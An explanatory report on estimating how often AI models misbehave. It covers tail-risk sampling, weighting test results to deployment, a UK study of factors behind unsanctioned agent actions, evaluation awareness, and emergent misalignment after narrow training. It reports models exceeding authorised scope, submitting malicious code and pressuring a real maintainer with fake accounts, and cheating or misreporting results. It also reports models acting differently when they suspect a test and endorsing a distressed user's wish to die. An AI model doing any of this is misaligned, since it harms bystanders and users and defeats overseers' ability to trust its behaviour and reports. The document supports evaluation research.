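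Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. In their check of longer replies, the trained models did not do this.

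In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare harmful answers without extrapolating. They sample answers from a version of the model that they have altered to misbehave often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, they count that answer as 1/1,000 of an occurrence. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires access to the model's weights.

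In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, if 10% of prompts produce very long answers, 10% of those produce extremely long ones, and 10% of those produce answers over some limit, then 1 prompt in 1,000 produces an answer over the limit. Their method needs only the model's answers and as few as 200 evaluations. However, they generate the prompts artificially, and they say the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

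### What the probability describes

A statement such as "the probability of failure is 0.1%" can refer to a long-run rate, a tendency of the model or a degree of belief.

A long-run rate is the fraction of conversations that would contain a failure if the conditions of use stayed the same. It depends on the users as well as the model. Eshra and colleagues, for example, always take the model's highest-scoring token, so each prompt either produces the behaviour or doesn't, and all the probability comes from the choice of prompts. Butler and Finelli think of ordinary software the same way. A program is either correct or incorrect, but it fails at unpredictable times because its inputs arrive unpredictably.

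An elicitation probability describes a tendency of the model, which the model has even if nobody ever sends the request.

The 50% probability that the next 3,000 conversations will all be clean is a degree of belief. Two evaluators with the same test record can reasonably hold different degrees of belief if they started with different priors. A degree of belief, unlike a long-run rate, can apply directly to a single event, such as tomorrow's first conversation.

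Models with the same long-run failure rate can have very different tendencies. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any request, and another always fails on 1 request in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both fail in 0.1% of conversations. Someone who sends the first model the same harmful request 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Repeating an unsuccessful request never helps with the second model, so an attacker has to find a different request that works, which will then work every time.

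We also cannot predict what will happen in a particular conversation from a rate alone. Suppose 99% of conversations are ordinary and have a failure rate of 0.01%, while the other 1% involve a user under severe stress and have a failure rate of about 9%. The overall rate of 0.1% is the right figure for estimating the number of failures in 10 million conversations, but it greatly understates the risk in a conversation with a user known to be under severe stress.

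Small differences between requests can matter as much. Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at just under 1 in a million. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, they estimated 19%.

The failure rate for a narrower group of conversations may fit a particular conversation better, but it is based on fewer tests. If 1% of the developer's 3,000 conversations involved users under severe stress, that is only 30 tests, and 0 failures in 30 gives an upper bound of 9.5%. The developer has to choose between a precise rate for conversations in general and an imprecise one for conversations with users under severe stress. Even an exact rate would not make the next answer certain, because a request with a 19% chance of producing a harmful answer may still produce a harmless one.

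## Applying a test result to the conditions of use

An exact failure rate for one mix of requests can be badly wrong for another. Suppose a company's office agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 routine requests, such as finding a file, and in 2 of every 100 long tasks under pressure, such as closing the month's accounts by 5 p.m. If 95% of the tests are routine requests and 5% are long tasks, the agent fails in about 0.11% of tests. If long tasks make up 30% of customers' requests, the same agent fails in about 0.61% of requests overall. Based on the tests, the company would expect about 1,100 failures in a million customer requests, but it would get about 6,100.

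### The deployed rate as a weighted sum

Write $w_s$ for the share of requests in deployment that belong to situation $s$, and $f_s$ for the failure rate in that situation. The deployed rate is then

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_s w_s f_s,\qquad\text{where }\sum_s w_s=1.$$

| Mix | From routine requests | From long tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests (95% routine, 5% long) | 0.95 × 0.01% = 0.0095% | 0.05 × 2% = 0.1% | 0.11% |
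| Use (70% routine, 30% long) | 0.70 × 0.01% = 0.007% | 0.30 × 2% = 0.6% | 0.61% |

A company that records separate failure rates for the two kinds of request can correct its forecast once it learns what customers ask for. The total of 0.11% isn't enough for this, because many pairs of rates produce that total. If both kinds of request failed 0.11% of the time, for example, the mix would make no difference.

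Each separate rate also needs enough tests behind it. If 5% of 3,000 tests are long tasks, that is 150 tests and about 3 failures. The exact interval for the failure rate on long tasks is then 0.4% to 5.7%, so the deployed rate could be anywhere from about 0.13% to 1.7%, even if the company knows the routine rate perfectly. If half of the tests had been long tasks and 30 of those had failed, that range would shrink to about 0.41% to 0.86%. Testing heavily where failures are common and applying the weights afterwards is therefore better than matching the tests to the expected mix of tasks.

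Now suppose that 1% of requests are of a kind nobody tested, such as requests that arrive from another company's agent. Their failure rate $u$ could be anything from 0 to 1. If the other 99% have the 70/30 mix, the deployed rate is

$$0.99\times 0.607\%+0.01\,u,$$

which is between 0.60% and 1.60%. More tests of the other 99% cannot make this range narrower than one percentage point. In a million requests, it is the difference between about 6,000 failures and 16,000. The company can narrow it only by testing the new kind of request or by assuming something about it. If it assumes that requests from other agents fail no more often than long tasks do, the upper limit falls to 0.62%, but the tests have not established that assumption.

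### Failure rates that depend on context

The figure of 2% for long tasks is itself an average. It will be wrong if customers' tasks are longer than the ones in the tests, or their deadlines tighter. Voudouris and colleagues would describe the agent by how its behaviour changes with such features. They write a disposition as

$$p(v\mid\pi,\theta),$$

the probability of a behaviour $v$ given features $\pi$ of the context and features $\theta$ of the system. For the office agent, $v$ might be deleting a protected file, and $\pi$ might include the length of the task and the time left before the deadline. $\theta$ covers whatever it is about the agent that affects the outcome. Evaluators do not need to know what that is, because they can keep the agent the same and change the context.

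Measuring a disposition then takes three steps:

1. Propose which features of the context cause the behaviour to become more or less likely.
2. Find a way to measure those features that does not depend on how the system behaves. Evaluators who call a task "high-pressure" because the agent failed at it will learn nothing about pressure.
3. Vary the features systematically and record how the probability of the behaviour changes, repeating each test because the output is partly random.

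Evaluators also have to specify whether they are measuring the model alone or the whole product, with its filters and tools.

Voudouris and colleagues argue that benchmark averages do not measure dispositions. Suppose a model solves 62.5% of the 12,500 competition problems in a mathematics benchmark. They compare this score to a temperature reading taken from a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. If five of the eight respond, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea would usually score higher, but the score depends on which indicators were chosen and cannot be used to predict how a ninth would respond.

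This criticism is fair when the score is treated as a measure of mathematical ability, but less damaging when the score is meant as a forecast. Voudouris and colleagues grant that a score on a representative sample of problems approaches the proportion of similar problems that the model would solve. If users' problems come in the same mix, that proportion is what a forecaster needs. It equals the weighted sum for one particular set of weights.

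They also object to a more elaborate method, item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. In its simplest form, each model has an ability $a$, each task has a difficulty $b$, and the probability of success is

$$\frac{e^{a-b}}{1+e^{a-b}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. But in most AI evaluations, researchers estimate a task's difficulty from how many models failed it, so they can't use the formula to predict performance on a task that no model has tried. If they instead link difficulty to something they can measure beforehand, such as the number of steps in a calculation, the formula can cover new tasks.

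One objection to red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave, is that it samples a very small and deliberately unusual set of contexts. A successful attack does not show whether the model would misbehave only under contrived provocation or in many ordinary situations. A company that expects attackers still has a good reason to red-team, because attackers search for unusual inputs too.

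Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their approach with honesty under pressure. Evaluators would vary how strongly a user morally justifies a request, how urgent the user's need seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. They would then count how often the model gives disallowed procedural advice, which has little to do with honesty, since a model that gives accurate instructions for a bomb is honest but unsafe. To measure honesty, evaluators could keep the same three features and count false statements, for instance when a user in a hurry asks the agent whether it ran a check that it skipped. The example is a sketch without data, but the mismatch matters because anyone who relied on the label "honesty" would be misled, even if the curve were carefully measured.

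### Predicting beyond the tested range

Some situations are too dangerous to test, and others have not arisen yet. Voudouris and colleagues think curves can help with both. Evaluators could vary the relevant features in harmless tasks and extend the curve to dangerous ones. The researchers compare this to how engineers estimate a material's tensile strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure.

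Engineers can estimate the strength of a piece of steel without breaking it by measuring its hardness and using a conversion table based on samples that were broken. Nobody has a comparable table for language models. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no mature theory of which features matter, and that the main scientific challenge is finding features that harmless and dangerous tasks share.

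Without such a theory, different curves can fit the same results. Suppose the office agent fails in 0.1% of one-hour tasks, 0.2% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of three-hour tasks. If the rate doubles with each extra hour, it will be 12.8% for eight-hour tasks. If it instead rises by 0.1 percentage points, then 0.2, then 0.3 and so on, it will be 2.9%. Both curves fit the three results exactly. Neither allows for a sudden change, which might happen if the agent's original instructions no longer fit in its working memory after five hours.

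A prediction for two-and-a-half-hour tasks is much safer, since both curves give roughly 0.3%. But even within the tested range, features may combine in ways nobody has tried, since twelve features with two values each have 4,096 combinations. An agent that rarely fails with either a tight deadline or an angry customer might fail often when it has both.

### The UK study of twelve factors

In a UK AI Security Institute study of this kind, *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the context in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. Each workplace gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", their term for actions that violate norms or people's intentions. In one, an assistant that chooses which messages a chief executive should see can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In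 another, a spam filter can classify a security alert about AI as spam.

The researchers called six of the features strategic, because they affect what a model pursuing its own goals would gain or risk by misbehaving.

| Feature | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic* | | |
| Goal | Whether the model's instructions gave it an aim | Among the largest effects |
| Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario had aims that conflicted with the model's | Among the largest effects, and larger for more capable models |
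| Threat | Whether the model faced replacement or restriction | Less consistent |
| Privacy | Whether the instructions claimed that people could see the model's reasoning | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a person would review its actions | Weak consistency, and seldom a large effect |
| Efficacy | Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Small |
| *Non-strategic* | | |
| Rules | Instructions not to do what people would disapprove of | Among the largest effects |
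| Independence | Instructions to act alone or to consult people | Among the largest effects |
| Reasoning | Instructions on how to think about the task | Usually in the expected direction |
| Irrelevant material | For example, 16 emails to sort instead of 8 | More misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, less in Meta's |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent direction |
| Label | The name of the tag around the model's reasoning | Very small |

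To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a formula for the odds of misbehaviour, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds}=e^{\,b+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12})}.$$

Here $b$ sets a starting level for each model and workplace, and each $c_i$ raises or lowers the odds according to the value of feature $F_i$. On this scale, changes from 1% to 2% and from 33% to 50% are about the same size, because both roughly double the odds.

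According to AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, having a goal and having a goal conflict each changed the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. An increase of that size would turn a rate of 1% into about 1.5%. Where either feature had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Across all twelve features, strategic ones accounted for about half of the explained variation, though that share depends partly on which features the researchers chose.

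These findings don't establish why goal conflict matters. In one workplace, a user asked the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models in the study almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. This counted as misbehaviour because time was short, though Järviniemi and colleagues note that asking may have been quite innocent.

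The overall misbehaviour rate of 21% would be a poor forecast of deployed behaviour. Most of the workplaces produced no misbehaviour at first, so the researchers changed them until misbehaviour appeared. They also made the riskier conditions more common. For example, 75% of runs included a goal conflict, and only 15% included an explicit instruction to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions. Rates also varied widely between workplaces. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of its runs in one workplace and in none of 1,448 runs in another.

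Revising a test until a model fails can also lead researchers to explain the failure wrongly. Suppose a model faces replacement in a test scenario, and researchers revise the scenario until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour, this does not show that the model was protecting itself. They tuned every detail of the scenario with the threat in it, so almost any change might have reduced misbehaviour. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

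Although the rates don't carry over, a developer could use the ratios to make a guess. If an agent misbehaves in 1 in 100,000 ordinary tasks, a factor of 1.5 would suggest 1.5 in 100,000 where there is a goal conflict. This is more reasonable than using the 21%, but the researchers say it is unclear how well their results apply to more natural settings. The formula also relies on each feature multiplying the odds by the same amount whatever the other features are. For a few models and workplaces, the researchers ran the same combinations 30 times each to see how much of the variation was due to chance. The formula explained on average only about half of the remaining variation, even with extra details of the scenarios added.

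### What a model says it would do

Asking a model how it would behave takes much less work than building a simulated company. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that rely on such questions in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. In a typical test, the model reads a few sentences describing a situation and chooses between two or three actions. Using the answers to predict what an agent will do requires two assumptions. The first is that the answers match the model's behaviour when it has a scaffold, the software that feeds an agent information and carries out its actions. The second is that its behaviour in some situations generalises to the rest of deployment.

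They concentrate on the scaffold and describe four ways in which answering differs from acting:

- **Inputs:** the questionnaire states the important facts, while an agent has to find them among a great deal of other material.
- **Outputs:** the questionnaire offers a few ready-made choices, while an agent builds its own plans out of many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction:** the questionnaire usually ends after one answer, while an agent sees the results of its actions and adapts.
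- **Internal processing:** an agent's scaffold may prompt it to plan and give it a memory.

In one example, a model is told in a questionnaire that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same position would see an office workspace full of lunch arrangements, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival's product and one cheerful email about an upgrade. It might not notice that the email concerned its own future, and nobody would have suggested that it copy itself.

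There is strong evidence that chat tests can fail to predict how a model behaves as an agent. In some studies, models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. In another, standard safety training on a misaligned model made it behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. The finding that scaffolds greatly improve performance at puzzles and machine-learning tasks is less relevant, because it concerns what models can do rather than what they tend to do. Another argument is that answers to questionnaires are unreliable because small changes in wording can alter them. But the behaviour of agents may be just as sensitive to small changes, in which case realistic tests have the same problem.

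Questionnaire answers could be useful even if they do not match a model's behaviour exactly. Employers use interviews although nobody behaves at work exactly as they do in an interview. If models that gave worse answers also behaved worse as agents, a questionnaire would be a useful early warning. Researchers could check this by giving the same models both kinds of test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their arguments preliminary and regard this as an open empirical question. Until someone has established the connection for the behaviour in question, a developer should not enter questionnaire scores into the weighted sum as if they were failure rates.

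After the July 2026 cyber test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its authorised scope, the UK institute found a clear mismatch between what the model said and what it did. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so someone who had only asked the question would have expected it to hold back. They found similar results in models from other companies.

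### When the model suspects a test

During the incident and in the simulated versions, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A model's belief that it is in a test can therefore be one of the features $\pi$ that affect its behaviour. This feature is especially awkward because it is usually more common in tests than in deployment, and evaluators can't easily remove it.

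Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluators' conversations, they will record a rate of

$$0.96\times 1\%+0.04\times 5\%=1.16\%.$$

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 1% of the conversations it suspects are tests and in 5% of the others. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, its deployed rate will be 4.8%, about four times the rate measured in testing. If it suspects a test in 90% of real conversations, the deployed rate will be only 1.4%. To correct a forecast, a developer therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test, both in testing and in deployment, and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour.

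Most published figures cover only how often models suspect a test during evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in testing by the UK's AISI, but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Reading what a model writes can therefore miss most cases in which it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the 80%, because a model can consider the possibility without being convinced of it.

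Mythos 5.2 also behaved much better than Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's tests, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement could mean that training has made the model respect limits more, that the model is better at spotting this kind of test, or both. Customers should see a similar improvement in the first case, but may see little or none in the second.

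XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the institute's cyber test because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to its system card, as quoted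 by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026.

#### How much the suspicion changes behaviour

Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2's recognition of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that there is such a connection. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema objects, the score does not measure whether the choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. For instance, a model might decide to write "this may be a test" in its reply and then act exactly as it would have anyway.

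The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it sees signs of a test is to change only those signs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Odds divided by |
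|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 6.8 |

Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. The added line had a much larger effect on Fable 5.2 than the factor of about 1.5 for goal conflict in the UK study. For Fable 5.1, the line made little difference. The model still cheated more than half the time after the prompt told it about the benchmark, so knowing about a test does not make every model behave well. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single task. The added line may also have acted as a hint not to cheat.

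Other results from the same experiment suggest that Fable 5.2's good behaviour depends on the type of test. On tasks that peralice's group designed to tempt models, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied, exaggerated its results and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

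The UK factor study also tested a label for the model's reasoning that is common in published alignment tests. Researchers had suspected that models behave differently when they see this label, but it had only a small effect on the most capable models. Telling models that a person would review their actions had no consistent effect. These results come from older models, and peralice's comparison suggests that sensitivity to such cues can change from one version to the next.

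The easier comparison, between runs in which a model voiced suspicion of a test and runs in which it didn't, can be misleading. In the UK study, goal conflict made misbehaviour more likely and made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to suspect a test. Suspicion and misbehaviour would therefore tend to occur together even if neither affected the other.

Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in ordinary use. The model can also be wrong, as Mythos 5 was about the software maintainer. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

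The upper bound on the failure rate that a developer can infer from 3,000 clean tests depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. If suspicion makes no difference, all 3,000 tests count, and the bound is 0.1%. If it could make any amount of difference, and the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only the other 120 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the bound for such conversations is 2.5%. Even that bound may be too low if the developer identified the 120 from what the model wrote, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention it when it recognised a test.

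## Actions out of character

Suppose a coding agent has finished 2,000 tasks and each time told the user truthfully whether its program passed the checks. On the next task it reports that every check passed, although the checks never ran. This report was out of character if "honest" still describes the agent accurately. Otherwise, it is evidence that the agent has a different character, and users should expect more false reports.

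In *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, Alvarez describes two ways of acting out of character. A person may act once from a motive that does not normally move them, as when a patient teacher humiliates a pupil out of spite, or may fail to act on one that normally does, as when a generous woman ignores a friend in need. In both cases, whether the act was out of character depends on the rest of the person's conduct, so a report of the act alone does not settle it.

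### Four explanations for one failure

At least four explanations fit the agent's false report:

- **Rare lapse:** the agent is honest but not perfectly so, and this was one of the few tasks where it failed.
- **Blocked disposition:** the agent is honest, but circumstances kept its honesty from having the usual result. It asked for the checks, a faulty tool returned the log of an earlier program, and the agent reported what it read.
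- **Changed disposition:** the agent used to be honest, but the company retrained it last week.
- **Wrong ascription:** the agent was never honest in general. Its programs passed in all 2,000 tasks, so it never had bad news to report.

Nobody can repeat the occasion on which a person acted out of character, but a developer who has kept the old version of a model can rerun the task. The developer can run it several hundred times on both versions, with and without the faulty tool, and then try similar tasks in which the checks fail.

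| Explanation | What the reruns would show | What to predict next |
|---|---|---|
| Rare lapse | Both versions seldom report falsely, in this task or similar ones | Honest reports, with a low failure rate that now includes this case |
| Blocked disposition | False reports when the tool is faulty, and almost none when it works | More false reports until someone repairs the tool, then honest ones |
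| Changed disposition | The old version reports truthfully and the new one often doesn't | Whatever tests of the new version support, since the old record no longer applies |
| Wrong ascription | Both versions often report falsely when checks fail | More false reports whenever there is bad news |

Real results may be less tidy. For example, the agent might report falsely in every rerun of this one task and almost never in any other.

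If the developer can't repeat the task, the judgement depends heavily on the earlier record. Suppose an honest agent reports falsely once in 10,000 tasks and a dishonest one once in 20, and the developer starts out 99% sure that the agent is honest. If its very first report is false, the probability that it is dishonest rises from 1% to

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.05}{0.01\times 0.05+0.99\times 0.0001}\approx 83\%.$$

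If the false report comes after 100 true ones, the probability that the agent is dishonest is only about 3%, because a dishonest agent would seldom complete 100 tasks without a false report. A second false report on the next task would raise the probability to 94%. This calculation assumes that the agent had opportunities to misreport during the 100 tasks. If every program passed, the true reports are very weak evidence of honesty.

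The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of act. Alvarez allows that one action can occasionally be enough to establish a trait. Forging log files to hide a skipped check is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than writing a careless sentence in a summary, because an honest agent would hardly ever forge logs.

### What psychologists found about traits

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, in games and at home. For example, a child might mark their own schoolwork with the answers in front of them. The correlation between different kinds of honesty test averaged only about 0.23, so a child's conduct in one accounted for about 5% of the variation in another. If honesty were a uniform trait, the children who cheated in one setting would mostly have been the ones who cheated in the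 others.

Walter Mischel reviewed this and later research in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. According to Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), the studies Mischel reviewed consistently found correlations between behaviour in different situations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. About four decades after his book, Mischel wrote that researchers had looked for the coherence of personality in the wrong places. They had assumed that people would keep the same rank order in every situation, so that the most conscientious child at school would also be the most conscientious at home.

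Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, much as a single exam question is a poor measure of knowledge. In four studies he averaged people's behaviour over more and more occasions. The averages became highly stable, whether the data came from observed conduct, from people's ratings of themselves or from other people's ratings of them. A standard formula shows why. If single acts have a correlation of $r$ with one another, averages of $k$ acts have a correlation of

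$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If single acts correlate at 0.23, as Hartshorne and May found, averages of 9 acts would correlate at 0.73 and averages of 30 acts at 0.90. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* explains that people are sometimes more assertive than usual and sometimes less, and that these variations tend to cancel out.

Fleeson tested this in a 2001 study of everyday behaviour. In studies of this kind, participants carry a pocket computer for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, on a scale of 1 to 7, for traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The typical person's ratings varied more between occasions than average ratings varied between people. They varied about as much as the person's emotions. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another. Knowing that a colleague is extraverted therefore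 helps a great deal in predicting how sociable she will be this month, but much less in predicting whether she will speak up at this afternoon's meeting.

Fleeson concluded that both sides had been right, and the evidence supports him on everyday human behaviour. One week of a person's life resembles the next, with much the same work, meals and company. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion about AI models. Mischel and Philip Peake objected to Epstein in 1982 that averaging over repeated occasions improves predictions much more for the same kind of situation than for a different kind. A developer who runs 10,000 short coding tasks will get a very stable average for such tasks, but may learn little about how the model treats a grieving user.

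The psychologists were also studying common behaviour. People show how sociable they are throughout the day, so every rating provides information. If a model fails once in 5,000 conversations, most conversations provide very little. A correlation of 0.9 also mainly reflects how people compare with one another. An evaluator could rank ten models correctly from safest to least safe and still underestimate all their failure rates by a factor of ten.

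Some psychologists took the middle position that personality consists partly of how a person reacts to particular situations. Two children may become aggressive equally often, one when other children tease him and the other when an adult scolds him. A teacher who knows both patterns can predict more than one who knows only how often each child is aggressive. Voudouris and colleagues apply the same idea to AI when they propose measuring how a model's behaviour changes with its context.

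### Emergent misalignment after narrow training

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or recommended violence as a way to make money quickly. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

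The extra training changed the model's disposition, so tests run beforehand would have predicted its later behaviour badly. But a new set of ordinary questions would have exposed the change within a few dozen answers.

Later experiments produced models that pass the usual questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied several methods that developers use to prevent or repair emergent misalignment, such as mixing the bad examples with good ones. They asked each model the usual questions, first as normal and then with a cue resembling the bad training data.

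| Model and training | Misaligned answers to the usual questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% when a user is bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer must be in the form of a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% with the same format |
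| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% with the same format |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentions preparing a class |

Evaluators usually collect 100 answers to each of the eight questions. If all 800 are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for those questions is about 0.4%, but this bound does not cover the same questions in a different format. The GPT-4o model with the poisonous recipes also did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. A developer who relied on these tests to call the models in the second and third rows safe would have been wrong. The misaligned answers were not out of character, because more than a fifth of answers were misaligned when the cue was present.

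A developer who knows what was in the training data can guess some cues, such as fish or Python, but others are much harder to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, while instructing it to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. When asked their name without that instruction, seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time, but with it, nearly all answers made that claim. Even when told never to adopt an unexpected character, the models made the claim in a substantial share of answers.

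These experiments were small and artificial, but any bad examples in the enormous collections of text that companies use to train models will also be mixed with good ones. The results are somewhat reassuring, since the additional good training left little misalignment even when the cue was present.

The usual eight questions can also miss kinds of harm they don't cover. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight openly available models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours with 3,202 test items. They score an increase in a behaviour's rate as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.5. On average, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but their increase in discrimination scored 0.18. Models trained on one set of bad mathematics also gave no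 misaligned answers to those questions, but their increase in deception scored 0.31.

Results on the usual questions still indicated fairly well how much a model had changed overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, but they indicated poorly which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of trained models with identical results on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

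Susceptibility varied widely, from an average change of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's change may partly reflect lost ability, because its scores on capability tests also fell by nearly 7 percentage points. Qwen's small change may reflect the training method, which adjusted only some parts of that model's unusual design. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

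Researchers may eventually be able to predict where such changes will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but varies in degree from question to question. A model's internal activity as it read a question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how misaligned its answer would be after that training.

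### Drift away from the assistant persona

A model can also depart from its usual behaviour without retraining. Companies train chatbots to act as helpful assistants, and researchers call a gradual move away from that role during a conversation "persona drift". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

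In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models drift from their default role. They recorded the internal activity of three openly available models, both when the models played up to 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a ghost and a demon, and when they answered as themselves. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gave a scale for how close a model is to its default role at any moment. The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas.

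The models stayed within their normal range when helping with coding and writing. They drifted much further when the user worked through emotional problems as if in therapy, or discussed whether AI is conscious. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, so the length of the conversation did not fully explain the drift. However, that message depended on what had come before.

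In one conversation, a simulated user who was developing a theory of AI consciousness said their family was worried. The model Qwen 3 32B answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to recognise an emergency. Lu and colleagues present these as individual cases and do not estimate how often such replies occur in long conversations.

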